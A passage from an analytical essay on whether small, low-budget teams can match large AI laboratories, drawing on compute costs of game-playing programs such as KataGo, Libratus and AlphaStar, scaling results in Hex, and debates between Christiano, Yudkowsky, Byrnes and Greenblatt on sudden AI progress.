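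*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development. It doesn't divide that amount between experiments and final runs.

For a few of the game programs, the published runs allow a rough comparison:

| Project | Research computing | Share used by final runs |
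|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Generals.io program | At least 3,600 GPU-hours | At most 19% |
| AlphaGo Zero | About $10 million (Carey's guess) | About 30% |
| KataGo, June 2019 | At least 1,100 GPU-days | At most 46% |

The shares for KataGo and the Generals.io program are upper limits because they count only the runs the researchers listed. Jane Street provided computing power for numerous smaller KataGo tests as well as the main training, according to the project page. Wu ran KataGo's listed tests to measure how much each technique had helped, so one can infer little from them about how much he spent finding the techniques.

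If Pluribus's final run also used a tenth of the project's computing, the total cost was still only about $1,400. Experiments are a bigger obstacle in Go. Wu wrote on Jane Street's blog that he soon had many ideas he could test properly only with at least part of a self-play run. He ran those tests with the company's help.

A project's cost also includes its failed attempts. Claudico, the program that lost to professionals in 2015, took two to three million hours of supercomputer time, according to Campus Technology's *Carnegie Mellon AI Ups the Ante in 20-Day Poker Fest* (2017). Baby Tartanian8 took another two million. Together they would add about 30% to the computing time for Libratus, though some of that work also served other purposes.

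Even the computing total for Libratus depends on when the count ends. The figure of 15 million core-hours dates from the start of the match, while Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *PSC System Powers Libratus, and More* (2017), published just after the match, gives 19 million. The program kept computing throughout the match, which probably explains most of the difference.

### Machines that someone else paid for

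In all seven cases where the supplier is known, the team used machines that belonged to an employer, a university, a sponsor or a public computing center, so some teams had access to far more computing power than they could have bought.

Libratus needed its access to the Bridges supercomputer, which Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* credits with making the victory possible. TOP500's *Bridges Supercomputer Used to Build AI Model for Beating Humans at Poker* reports that Bridges was 33 times as fast as the machine that had run Claudico and had eight and a half times the memory. Libratus also had five to seven times as many core-hours as Claudico.

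Pluribus depended on Bridges much less. It was trained on a computer with 3 terabytes of memory, but Brown and Sandholm reported that its blueprint strategy needed less than 512 gigabytes, so a rented server would have been enough.

Sponsors may want something in return. University of Alberta's *Chinook vs. Tinsley* reports that the sponsors of the 1992 match provided Chinook's computer. An employee of Silicon Graphics, which made the machine, also built an animated display for the audience. When the company sponsored the 1994 match, the president of its trading arm said in the announcement that Tinsley was pushing the company's technology to the limit. A match against a famous champion was good advertising, so someone with an equally good program for an obscure game would have had much less to offer a sponsor.

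KataGo's cost falls between those of Libratus and Pluribus. A determined hobbyist might have paid for the main run, but probably not for the failed and exploratory runs too. Jane Street's support let Wu work alone without the usual limits on what one person can afford.

### How falling prices change the comparison

A 1994 budget and a 2025 budget are hard to compare because the same money buys far more computing now. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu studied 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that the calculations per second a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years.

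KataGo's main run took place in 2019, about six years before the one for Ataraxos. If the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, it fell by a factor of 2^(6/2.5) ≈ 5.3 in between. KataGo's $37,000 run would then have cost about $7,000 in 2025, while Ataraxos cost just under $8,000. Better hardware could therefore account for the whole difference in price between the two projects.

Comparing the processors gives a similar answer. KataGo used V100s, which have a peak speed of about 125 trillion operations per second, while Ataraxos used H100s, which can reach about 989 trillion. An H100 also cost slightly less per hour in 2025 ($2.60) than the assumed $3 for a V100 in 2019. At peak speed, the same amount of computing would therefore cost about a ninth as much in 2025, which puts KataGo's run at around $4,000. Programs rarely reach peak speed, so the true figure could be higher.

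The trend fits the 1990s less well. Silicon Graphics's 1994 machine was worth half a million dollars, and nine years later O'Connor compared it to a common desktop PC. If performance per dollar had doubled every two and a half years, the price would have fallen only to about $41,000. Either ordinary computers improved faster in those years, or buyers paid a large premium for a machine with many processors. A price conversion over three decades could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

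Falling prices bring more problems within reach of a small budget. Someone who waits six years can run a KataGo-sized experiment for a fifth of the money, using the same methods. But falling prices help large teams too, so they don't by themselves give small teams an advantage.

### Being first and following

A team that goes first has to find out whether a result is possible at all. Tesauro in backgammon, Schaeffer's group in checkers, and the poker groups in Alberta, Prague and Pittsburgh all went first, as no large laboratory had already reached their goal.

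The small teams still relied heavily on earlier work, mostly academic and often their own. IJCAI's *Libratus live demonstration* calls Libratus the culmination of two decades of research in Sandholm's laboratory. The Pittsburgh center says that Brown and Sandholm "essentially started over" for Pluribus, but most of its code also came from that laboratory.

KataGo, RoseTTAFold and the 95-multiplication scheme followed results from large companies, so their developers knew that the goal was reachable and roughly how someone had reached it. This saves money because a team can skip most of the approaches that don't work, but the saving doesn't appear in a hardware budget.

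KataGo also drew on smaller projects. Wu (2019), in the paper *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, credits several of them:

- Leela Zero, the volunteer project, had started with small networks and enlarged them during training.
- Darkforest, the program by the small Facebook group that Brundage described, had learned to predict the opponent's reply.
- Another Go program, CGI, had used a network to predict who would own each part of the board.
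- Henrik Forsten had posted informal tests of search length on Leela Zero's discussion page, which suggested that the policy needed long searches.

The Leela Zero and ELF projects had also released their trained networks, so Wu had strong opponents to test KataGo against, whereas Tesauro had to find human champions to test his program.

Ataraxos belongs partly in each group. DeepMind's DeepNash had already reached expert level at Stratego, but no program had beaten the best human, so Ataraxos and its six developers were first only in the last step. Their result is better evidence that a small team can take that step than that it can make the whole rise from amateur play, because nobody knows whether the six could have done DeepMind's part or how much it would have cost them.

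It is hard to measure how much computing a company avoids by following the leaders, and the three companies compared here are too few to show a pattern. Denain and Wu reasoned that a follower should need fewer experiments, so its final runs should make up a larger share of its research computing. MiniMax's share is more than twice OpenAI's, as they expected. MiniMax may also have learned directly from its rivals, since Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its video models. That figure is a lower bound, because Denain and Wu could not also exclude the experiments behind those models.

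### The projects that nobody wrote up

Every case in the table succeeded in some way, because a programmer who spends two years on a game and gets nowhere usually publishes nothing. The table therefore can't show how often small teams succeed. It would list the same 14 successes whether 140 similar teams had tried (a 10% success rate) or 14,000 had (0.1%).

Reported costs are also skewed downward, because researchers are more likely to announce the price of a run if it is surprisingly low, as Facebook did with Pluribus.

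Public contests give a better idea of how many people tried, because the organizers know who entered before they know who won. Dozens of groups worked on poker and on protein structure. Most never produced a landmark result, though many contributed ideas that the winners used.

A small team that made fast progress is a counterexample to the claim that fast progress requires a large team, even though these cases leave out the small teams that failed. But someone deciding whether to fund a small team needs to know how often such teams succeed, and these cases don't show that.

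### What citations show about team size

A study of nearly all published research does not select cases for their success, though it still misses unpublished work. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They asked whether later researchers treated a paper as a new starting point or as one more step in an existing line of research.

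Their measure of disruption sorts later papers into three groups:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. D is 1 if all of these later papers cite the paper without its references, and −1 if they all cite both. A paper with a = 10, b = 5 and c = 15 has D = (10 − 5)/(10 + 5 + 15) ≈ 0.17.

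Average disruption fell as teams grew, and the difference was greater among highly cited papers. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, and their papers took longer to gain recognition. Topic explained only a small part of the pattern. When the same person worked in teams of different sizes, the smaller teams' work tended to be more disruptive.

The main criticism is that the measure is affected by the length of reference lists, which have grown over the decades. Longer lists give later authors more chances to cite one of a paper's references along with the paper itself. In the example, suppose that four of the ten papers in the first group each add one such reference. Then a falls to 6, b rises to 9, and D drops from 0.17 to −0.10, although the paper is no less original. Missing data can cause the opposite error. If a database has lost a paper's reference list, b and c are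 both zero, and the paper gets a perfect score of 1 as long as it has been cited.

In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli (2025) repeated the analysis and adjusted for effects such as citation inflation. They found that the link between team size and disruption was very small, and that it reversed for teams of eight or more, where larger teams were slightly more disruptive. The original finding may therefore partly reflect how people cite.

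Even if the finding holds, it applies only loosely to the cases in the table. Wu, Wang and Evans counted authors, not money or processors, so Libratus counts as small by their measure despite its 15 million core-hours. They also measured disruption rather than performance. KataGo was cheap and very strong, but it improved on a known method, which they associate with large teams. TD-Gammon fits the pattern better, since one author showed what self-play could do and others built on it for decades.

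## When scale decided the outcome

Large company laboratories, rather than small teams, built the first programs to beat a professional at full-sized Go, reach the top league of StarCraft II and beat the world champions at Dota 2. These laboratories had far more money than earlier groups, but they also had new ideas, so the fact that they were first doesn't show whether money or ideas mattered more.

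### Go before and after AlphaGo

In 2015 the best commercial Go programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, ranked 6 dan on the KGS Go server, a strong amateur level. Pachi, the best free program, ranked 2 dan. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reported that AlphaGo, running on one machine, won 494 of 495 games against these three programs and two weaker ones.

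The AlphaGo article has 20 authors. AlphaGo first spent three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs) learning to predict moves from about 30 million positions in human games. It then improved through self-play for a day, and a second network was trained for a week to estimate who was winning, each on 50 GPUs. Training took 1,450 GPU-days in total, not counting the self-play games that supplied the second network's training data. KataGo's 2019 run took 513 GPU-days on faster processors.

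Silver and colleagues also measured how AlphaGo's strength depended on its hardware during play.

| Program | Graphics processors | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pachi | None | 1298 |
| Zen | None | 1888 |
| Crazy Stone | None | 1929 |
| AlphaGo | 1 | 2181 |
| AlphaGo | 2 | 2738 |
| AlphaGo | 8 | 2890 |
| AlphaGo | 176 | 3140 |
| AlphaGo | 280 | 3168 |

Brundage had stressed AlphaGo's result on a single graphics processor, which was only about 250 Elo points above Crazy Stone, the best earlier program. But a second processor added 557 points, and the next 278 together added only 430. Anyone with two graphics processors could have run a program about 800 points stronger than Crazy Stone.

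AlphaGo's design also made a large difference. On the same eight-processor machine, it was rated 2177 when it judged positions only with its second network, 2416 when it did so only by playing quick games to the end, and 2890 when it averaged the two.

Later versions of AlphaGo used less hardware to play. NVIDIA's *Doing more with more* lists 176 GPUs for the version that beat Fan Hui, 48 TPUs for the one that beat Lee Sedol and four for AlphaGo Zero. Training still took a lot of computation, and Wu puts AlphaZero's main Go run at 41 TPU-years. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. According to AI Impacts, a new version in October won 89 of 100 games against the May version.

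Christiano compared AlphaGo and its successors with the earlier trend. Go programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980 (a stone is a free move at the start, worth roughly one amateur rank), and by 2012 they had reached 4 or 5 dan. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about four years later was four or five stones stronger, which was close to the trend. Its successors added about eight more stones. Christiano attributed three stones of the resulting lead over the trend to extra computing and equated the rest with about six years of normal progress.

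Christiano then repeated the calculation in Elo points. DeepMind rated its best system about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012. Programs had previously gained about 200 points a year, so DeepMind had made 16 years of progress in five, which would put it 11 years ahead of that pace. Christiano lowered this to seven to nine years to account for faster hardware and for self-play ratings that exaggerate differences between strong programs, but later settled on about ten.

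In the discussion that Christiano and colleagues published, Yudkowsky doubted that stones were a fair unit. He asked what the history of chess would look like measured in pawn handicaps, and whether the professional ranks were as close together in Elo as in stones. Going from 5-dan amateur to the level of the best professionals in four years seemed to him an enormous leap. He also suspected that the early 5-dan ratings held only under narrow conditions, such as particular time limits. Christiano replied that he was using "stone" to mean a fixed Elo difference, which DeepMind had set at 230 points.

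DeepMind's handicap games suggest that a stone is worth more Elo to stronger programs, whereas computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* assumes that a stone means the same at every level. Four handicap stones, equivalent to three free moves under DeepMind's rules, raised Pachi's rating by 458 points, Zen's by 525 and Crazy Stone's by 597. A free move was worth about 150 points to Pachi, the weakest of the three, and 200 to Crazy Stone, the strongest. If this pattern continues among professionals, DeepMind's lead over the trend looks smaller in stones than in Elo, but it is large in both.

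DeepMind's resources probably brought superhuman Go forward by several years, but once the method was public, KataGo reached the same level with a small fraction of the computing power.

### StarCraft II and Dota 2

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. Players see only part of the map in both games. A game of Dota 2 involves about 20,000 decisions, compared with about 150 moves in Go.

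DeepMind built AlphaStar to play StarCraft II (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). OpenAI built OpenAI Five to play Dota 2 (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

| | AlphaStar | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 42 | 25 |
| Training time | 44 days | 180 days, spread over ten months |
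| Hardware | 384 TPUs and about 50,000 processor cores | Up to 1,536 graphics processors to update the network, and more machines to play the games |
| Best result | Rating above 99.8% of ranked players | Beat the world champions 2–0 |
| Limits | Four maps | 17 of 117 heroes, some items left out |

Researchers had held StarCraft competitions for about a decade, yet Vinyals and colleagues report that no program had beaten professionals or even strong casual players.

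AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games, and this alone put it above 84% of players. In a shortened test, a version trained without the recordings was weaker than the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent.

In StarCraft, as in Stratego, self-play can cycle through strategies without improving, so DeepMind trained a "league" of 12 programs. It trained three of them, one for each of the game's races, to beat all the others, and the other nine to find weaknesses. Three-quarters of the training hardware therefore went into producing good opponents. In a smaller test, adding such opponents raised the main programs' rating from 1540 to 1824.

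Each of the 12 programs played 16,000 games at once, on the equivalent of 4,200 processor cores. Running these games for 44 days comes to about 53 million core-hours, not counting the TPUs. That is more than three times the total for Libratus.

AlphaStar's final rating was above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players, so as many as 180 people may have been better. It was therefore not superhuman. It also played anonymously, which gave opponents little chance to study it for weaknesses.

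The evidence for OpenAI Five is stronger. Its 2–0 win over the champions is weak evidence, because an equal opponent would win two games in a row a quarter of the time. But it then played 7,257 games against the public and won 99.4% of them, or 99% if the 3,140 games that people abandoned are excluded. Twenty-nine teams beat it. OpenAI Five was probably better than the best teams at its reduced version of Dota 2, but nobody knows how it would have done with all 117 heroes.

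OpenAI later beat its own result with about a fifth of the computing. The original run used about 770 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion calculations per second), and the team changed the game settings or the network more than 20 times during it. A fresh run with the final settings took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, and the new program won over 98% of its games against the old one.

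Much of the hardware only saved time. In tests of early training, eight times as much hardware made learning about 2.5 times as fast. Berner and colleagues estimated that the fresh run would have taken at least five months instead of two with the smaller setup.

At an H100's peak speed, 150 petaflop/s-days would take about 3,600 GPU-hours, not much more than Ataraxos used. Real programs run well below peak speed, but the neural network is no longer the main obstacle for a small team. The main obstacle is probably running the game. OpenAI ran Dota 2 at about half its normal speed because each machine could then run slightly more than twice as many games at once.

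*TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a StarCraft II program that could compete with expert human players after training with far less computing than AlphaStar. It borrowed several of AlphaStar's techniques, and its developers tested it against selected strong players, not on the public ranking. The programs in *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021), built on a much smaller budget, trained for several days and could compete only with some of the game's built-in opponents. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists three studies that improved on AlphaStar's league training, but no small outside team seems to have matched AlphaStar or OpenAI Five.

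### How strength grew with computing in Hex

Jones (2021) measured how much playing strength a given amount of computing produces in the board game Hex. Players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The rules are the same on any size of board, so Jones could make the game gradually harder by enlarging the board. He wrote a simulator that ran on graphics processors and trained AlphaZero-style programs on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using about 500 GPU-hours.

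On boards of every size, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points until the program played perfectly. A program with twice as much training as its opponent would therefore be rated about 150 points higher (500 × log₁₀(2)) and score about 70% against it. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven.

A team with just enough computing power for perfect play on a 7×7 board has only a seventh of what it needs on an 8×8 board, so its program there falls 500 × log₁₀(7) ≈ 423 points short of perfect play.

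| Board | Computing needed for perfect play (7×7 = 1) | Points short with the 7×7 budget | Expected score against a perfect player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 8×8 | 7 | 423 | 8% |
| 9×9 | 49 | 845 | 0.8% |

The same figures show what a better method is worth. A team with a thousandth of its rival's computing would be 1,500 points behind if both used the same method. A method 50 times as efficient, like KataGo's, would make up about 850 of those points. (Go may have a different rate from Hex, so this only illustrates the size of the effect.)

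Jones also found that ten times as much training allowed about 15 times less search during play, so a program that examined 150 positions per move could play equally well with 10. A team that needs only a few games can therefore save money by training less and searching more.

Jones fitted the pattern to the smaller boards and used it to predict results on the larger ones. The predictions improved as he included more sizes. If the factor of seven continued to hold, an 11×11 board would need 49 times as much computing as a 9×9 board, and a 13×13 board about 2,400 times as much. Before committing money to a problem, a small team can use this kind of estimate to find out whether it can afford to work on it. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar patterns in Connect Four and Pentago.

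### Sutton's argument and three small-team programs

Richard Sutton, who published TD(λ), made the best-known general argument for scale in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers often build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps at first, but the program eventually stops improving. As computing gets cheaper, general methods that can use it, mainly search and learning, overtake the hand-built ones. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

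Chinook broadly fits Sutton's argument, even though its team tuned the evaluation function by hand after automatic methods had done worse. The program also relied on deep search and endgame databases, which both benefit from faster computers. Human knowledge gave Chinook an advantage when it was competing, but general learning caught up a few years later. In 2001 Schaeffer, Markian Hlynka and Vili Jussila reported in *Temporal Difference Learning Applied to a High-Performance Game-Playing Program* that TD learning could produce weights about as good as the hand-tuned ones.

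KataGo only partly fits this pattern. Most of its measured savings in computing came from general techniques, but built-in knowledge of Go also saved a substantial amount. Wu concluded that such knowledge was far from obsolete, even though AlphaZero had succeeded without it. With that knowledge still built in, KataGo kept improving when volunteers later supplied much more computing.

Ataraxos beat the best human Stratego player with about 1/500 of DeepNash's computing cost, so a larger budget doesn't always produce a better result. But Sutton was comparing kinds of methods, not budgets, and Ataraxos is a general method that also worked in three other games. The large projects used more human help in some ways. AlphaStar imitated people, and OpenAI's team wrote rules for which items its heroes should buy.

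Sutton's argument therefore holds up fairly well as a claim about which methods last, but it is a poor guide to which team will succeed first, because one general method can be hundreds of times cheaper than another.

### Algorithms that work better at scale

A small team gains less from published ideas if those ideas work best on large computers. The most detailed evidence on this comes from language models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Its main calculation assumed the same gain for large and small models, because the data contained little evidence of a difference.

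In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from a small model one at a time. Most of these improvements raised training efficiency by less than a factor of two. The separate gains multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the combined gain was only 7.9 because the improvements partly overlapped.

The largest gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time, with transformers, and it grew with scale. A transformer needed about an eighth of the computing that an LSTM did to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 1/29 to reach a higher level. Extrapolating the curves for both networks gave a gain of about 77 times at the computing levels of 2017, and 352 times at those of 2023 even for an early type of transformer.

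With the other improvements included, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of about 3,360 times at the 2023 level. For small models, the total gain was under 100 times and possibly only 20 times, less than the 32 times they give for ten years of hardware progress. A developer with a small budget may therefore have gained more from cheaper chips than from a decade of better algorithms.

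The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million weights, so their figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. They also acknowledge that better settings might have improved the LSTMs. The results for small models are more reliable because they come mostly from direct tests.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that algorithmic progress has favored large models, and illustrates it with an extreme case:

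capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithm and T is the amount of computing used for training. Raising A from 10 to 100 changes nothing when T is 10, but makes the result ten times as good when T is 100.

The paper also suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large computers because their computers kept getting larger. If so, people with small budgets might find methods suited to small computers. KataGo and Ataraxos provide some support for this, because their developers designed for limited computing power and greatly reduced the amount needed.

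A small team risks discarding a good idea because, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, a method could look useless in a small test but be excellent at scale. Running tests at several sizes, as Jones did, can show whether a method's advantage grows with scale.

### When ideas can replace scale

Four conditions seem to help small teams use ideas in place of more computing power, though each has exceptions: a fast simulator, an exact score, a bounded problem and a known method to improve.

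A fast simulator generates training games with very little compute. The Generals.io simulator could play all the turns in the final training run in 16 minutes on one graphics processor, whereas DeepMind used 53 million core-hours for StarCraft II. But Keisler didn't need a fast simulator to train a weather model for $370, because a public archive already contained the training examples.

An exact score lets a program judge millions of attempts without human help, but the score also has to come early enough for the program to learn from it. Exact scoring worked very well in the flip searches, where the score was the number of multiplications. Dota 2 also has a clear winner, but one result after 20,000 decisions gives a program very little to learn from, so OpenAI had to reward its program during the game for things like collecting resources.

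Checkers is a bounded problem. Its rules stay fixed, and Schaeffer's group could solve every position with ten or fewer pieces. Dota 2's publisher kept changing the game, and OpenAI had to switch to a new version eight days before playing the champions. The number of possible positions matters less than one might expect. Go has vastly more positions than checkers, yet KataGo learned it on a modest budget. In Hex, going from an 8×8 to a 9×9 board adds 17 cells, each of which can be empty or hold either player's stone. That multiplies the possible arrangements by 3¹⁷, or about 129 million, but Jones needed only about seven times as much computing.

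A team that starts from a known method avoids paying for most of the failed experiments behind it, as Wu did. TD-Gammon is the main exception, because although Tesauro had Sutton's learning rule, nobody had used it to build a champion-level program before.

A large team may win even when most of these conditions hold. Protein structure prediction had a reliable score, a public archive and published methods, but DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 beat every academic group by a wide margin.

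The four conditions come from these same cases, so a new case would test them better. StarCraft II would be a good choice, because it has a clear winner and a published method but no fast simulator. If someone writes one that runs entirely on graphics processors and small teams still can't match AlphaStar, then simulation speed probably wasn't what held them back.

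## Whether a small team could do the same with general-purpose AI

General-purpose AI systems, such as large language models, handle many kinds of tasks rather than one game. They meet only some of the conditions that helped small teams elsewhere: a fast simulator, an exact score, a bounded problem and a known method.

Some general-purpose AI tasks can be scored exactly. A computer can run a program's tests or check a formal proof, so a model can train on coding and math problems without a human judge. But nobody can score a business plan that way, and no simulator can run the founding of a company a million times. The range of tasks is also unlimited, because users can ask for anything. The transformer is a known method, but Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage over older networks was much greater at large scale.

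A small team therefore has to use someone else's model or find a much cheaper method. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how likely a better method is to suddenly overtake a whole industry.

### Innovation and industry

In a discussion published with colleagues, Christiano agreed that the difference between their views is like "innovation" versus "industry". Few people work on an innovation at first, so one good idea can improve it a lot. If it starts to matter, it attracts money and people, and progress then comes from many small improvements. Christiano thinks that big jumps are rare to begin with and become much rarer as a field grows in this way. He expects AI to develop like computers, airplanes or solar panels, and in 2021 he already considered deep learning a typical industry that was scaling up predictably.

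Yudkowsky thinks of general AI as a single invention, like the Wright brothers' first airplane. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he rejects the intuition that a system with 95% of the technology should have at least 10% of the impact. He points out that chimpanzees have nearly all the biological equipment of a human brain but have never got 10% of the way to the moon. He also asks which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value.

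Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that AI's usefulness should rise more steadily, because developers are trying to make AI useful, whereas evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. A fairly small genetic change gave humans abilities in many areas at once, so designs with that property exist, and AI developers might come across one too.

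They also disagreed about the historical examples. Christiano pointed out that the Wright brothers' airplane had to get much better before it mattered, and that aviation became more like an industry in the process. He considered the atomic bomb closer to what Yudkowsky expects than almost any other technology. The bomb may be a precedent for a sudden jump, but it isn't one for a small team, because the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending.

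Yudkowsky's use of AlphaGo has a similar problem. He argued that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go despite containing very little that was new in AI. If so, it is more likely that DeepMind's spending explains the jump, as Christiano had been saying.

In November 2021 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, asked Yudkowsky whether people with $1 million to $10 million a year might overtake laboratories spending over $1 billion. Yudkowsky replied that this was possible in principle but not what he mainly expected, because many of the interesting recent results had come from people using huge amounts of computing. Christiano gave a 10–20% chance to the kind of abrupt change that Yudkowsky imagined, so they were arguing about how likely such a change is.

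The same month, Yudkowsky thought he had found a result that contradicted Christiano's view. A university group's program, EfficientZero, had learned to play Atari video games from about two hours of play per game. Its average score was 2.7 times the previous best for that amount of practice. By one estimate, earlier programs would have needed about four times as much practice to play as well, which is a better measure of the improvement than the score. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought roughly fourfold and twofold improvements, so another fourfold improvement was not a surprise. Yudkowsky conceded the point, though both thought it was only a small piece of evidence.

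The previous best program for learning from so little play also came from a small academic group, not from DeepMind. University researchers could lead on this problem because it limited how much a program could practice, so a large computing budget helped less.

### Which fields count as uncrowded

A commenter on the published discussion made the more basic objection that whether a field looks crowded depends on where one draws its boundary. Many people were trying to fly when the Wright brothers started, counting balloons and airships, but far fewer were working on heavier-than-air flight. After any surprise, a defender of Christiano's view could say that the winners had been working in a small field of their own. If a small group built general AI with some new "Technology X", the defender could say that few people had been working on Technology X, even though many were working on AI.

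Christiano replied with a testable claim. He would be surprised if a technology few people were working on rapidly overtook the best existing one at something people care about a lot. He said this happens but accounts for a minority of progress. In his view, a new technology usually starts out worse than the old one, and in an important field people notice it and invest in it well before it pulls ahead, as they did with solar power and digital computers.

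Another commenter didn't see a problem, because progress should be jumpier in narrow fields than in broad ones, where many small jumps average out. The first commenter accepted this but doubted that averaging would remove all the jumps, since a few inventions matter far more than the rest. The commenter also suggested that steady progress might be the cause of a crowded field and not the result, because a field that offers many small, profitable improvements attracts a lot of people.

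The objection is right about explanations that people give afterward. Someone could say, for example, that KataGo isn't evidence against Christiano's view because cheap training was a neglected part of Go research, but nobody had identified it as a separate field beforehand. Christiano's reply avoids this problem as long as people name the task and the best existing method in advance. It also makes his view easier to disprove, because one small group suddenly overtaking the leading language models would be strong evidence against it.

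### Byrnes's case for a far cheaper method

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that a small team could do the same with general-purpose AI. He believes that large language models will never become superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than humans at figuring things out in essentially every field. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet.

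Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The instructions for building it have to fit in the genome, so its algorithm can't be extremely complicated. Brains with the same basic design have also learned farming, physics and rocketry, none of which they evolved for. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, and that language models make up for lacking this core with enormous amounts of computing and engineering.

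Byrnes guesses that training a human-level system from scratch would take about one gaming graphics card, or a thousandth of the computing that went into leading language models in 2022. He also guesses that once the new method does anything impressive, making it superintelligent would take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast, puts that last stage at millions of person-years.

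Under the first estimate, many of the teams in the earlier cases could afford the training run. Byrnes uses a figure of 2 × 10²⁵ calculations for GPT-4, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²². At an H100's peak speed of 989 trillion calculations per second, that would take about 5,600 GPU-hours, or $15,000 at $2.60 an hour. Real programs run more slowly, but at a fifth of peak speed the run would still cost only about $73,000. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford to do it.

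The second estimate, 0 to 30 person-years, excludes the work of finding the method and getting it to do something impressive, which Byrnes thinks is most of the job. He says people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how the brain learns, and haven't succeeded.

Byrnes compares the process to AlphaZero, which started from nothing and had to work up to human level, but then needed little more to go far beyond it. KataGo's 2019 run followed the same pattern, going from strong amateur to superhuman in about a week, although Wu already knew that the method worked.

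### Objections to the cheap route

One objection is that someone would already have found a much better method if one existed. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a lot of profit at stake, but lists a few ideas that arguably could have come much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was still open in 2025 despite a $1 million prize. That example now supports both sides, because mathematicians failed to prove the hypothesis for over 160 years, but it was proved with the help of AI in November 2026.

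Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, gave a more detailed objection in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. Greenblatt argues that people will have a worse version of the method before they have the complete one. That version might need 1,000 times as much computing power as the brain and still be useful, especially in combination with language models. The people with the most processors would then be the first to get impressive results from it. Greenblatt expects someone with a large cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

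He also questioned the comparison with AlphaZero. Chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. He estimated that even with AlphaZero's method, going from a skilled human's level to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times as much computing. How much this matters depends on the cost of reaching a skilled human's level. If that is $100, then 300 times as much is $30,000, but if it is $100 million, even 30 times as much is $3 billion. The objection is therefore much weaker if Byrnes is right about how much computing is needed.

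Byrnes replied that a partial version wouldn't be impressive, because it would have to do things that language models can't, and he thinks only a nearly finished version could. He also doubted that adding imitation of human text would help. When a person hears something confusing, they ask what it means, whereas a language model in training learns to repeat it. Greenblatt answered that people learn by imitation too, and that developers would find some way to use the data.

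Greenblatt's account seems more likely, because new methods have usually worked poorly before they worked well. TD-Gammon's first version was weaker than its last, and AlphaFold improved greatly between 2018 and 2020. But Byrnes is predicting an exception to this pattern, and nobody can rule that out without knowing what the missing algorithm is.

### A tiny model that solves reasoning puzzles

Small teams have built cheap programs that beat much larger general models on particular reasoning tests. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, published the Tiny Recursive Model as sole author. It has about seven million weights, while large language models have hundreds of billions. It runs the same two-layer network many times on a puzzle, updating intermediate values and then its answer, so later passes can correct earlier mistakes.

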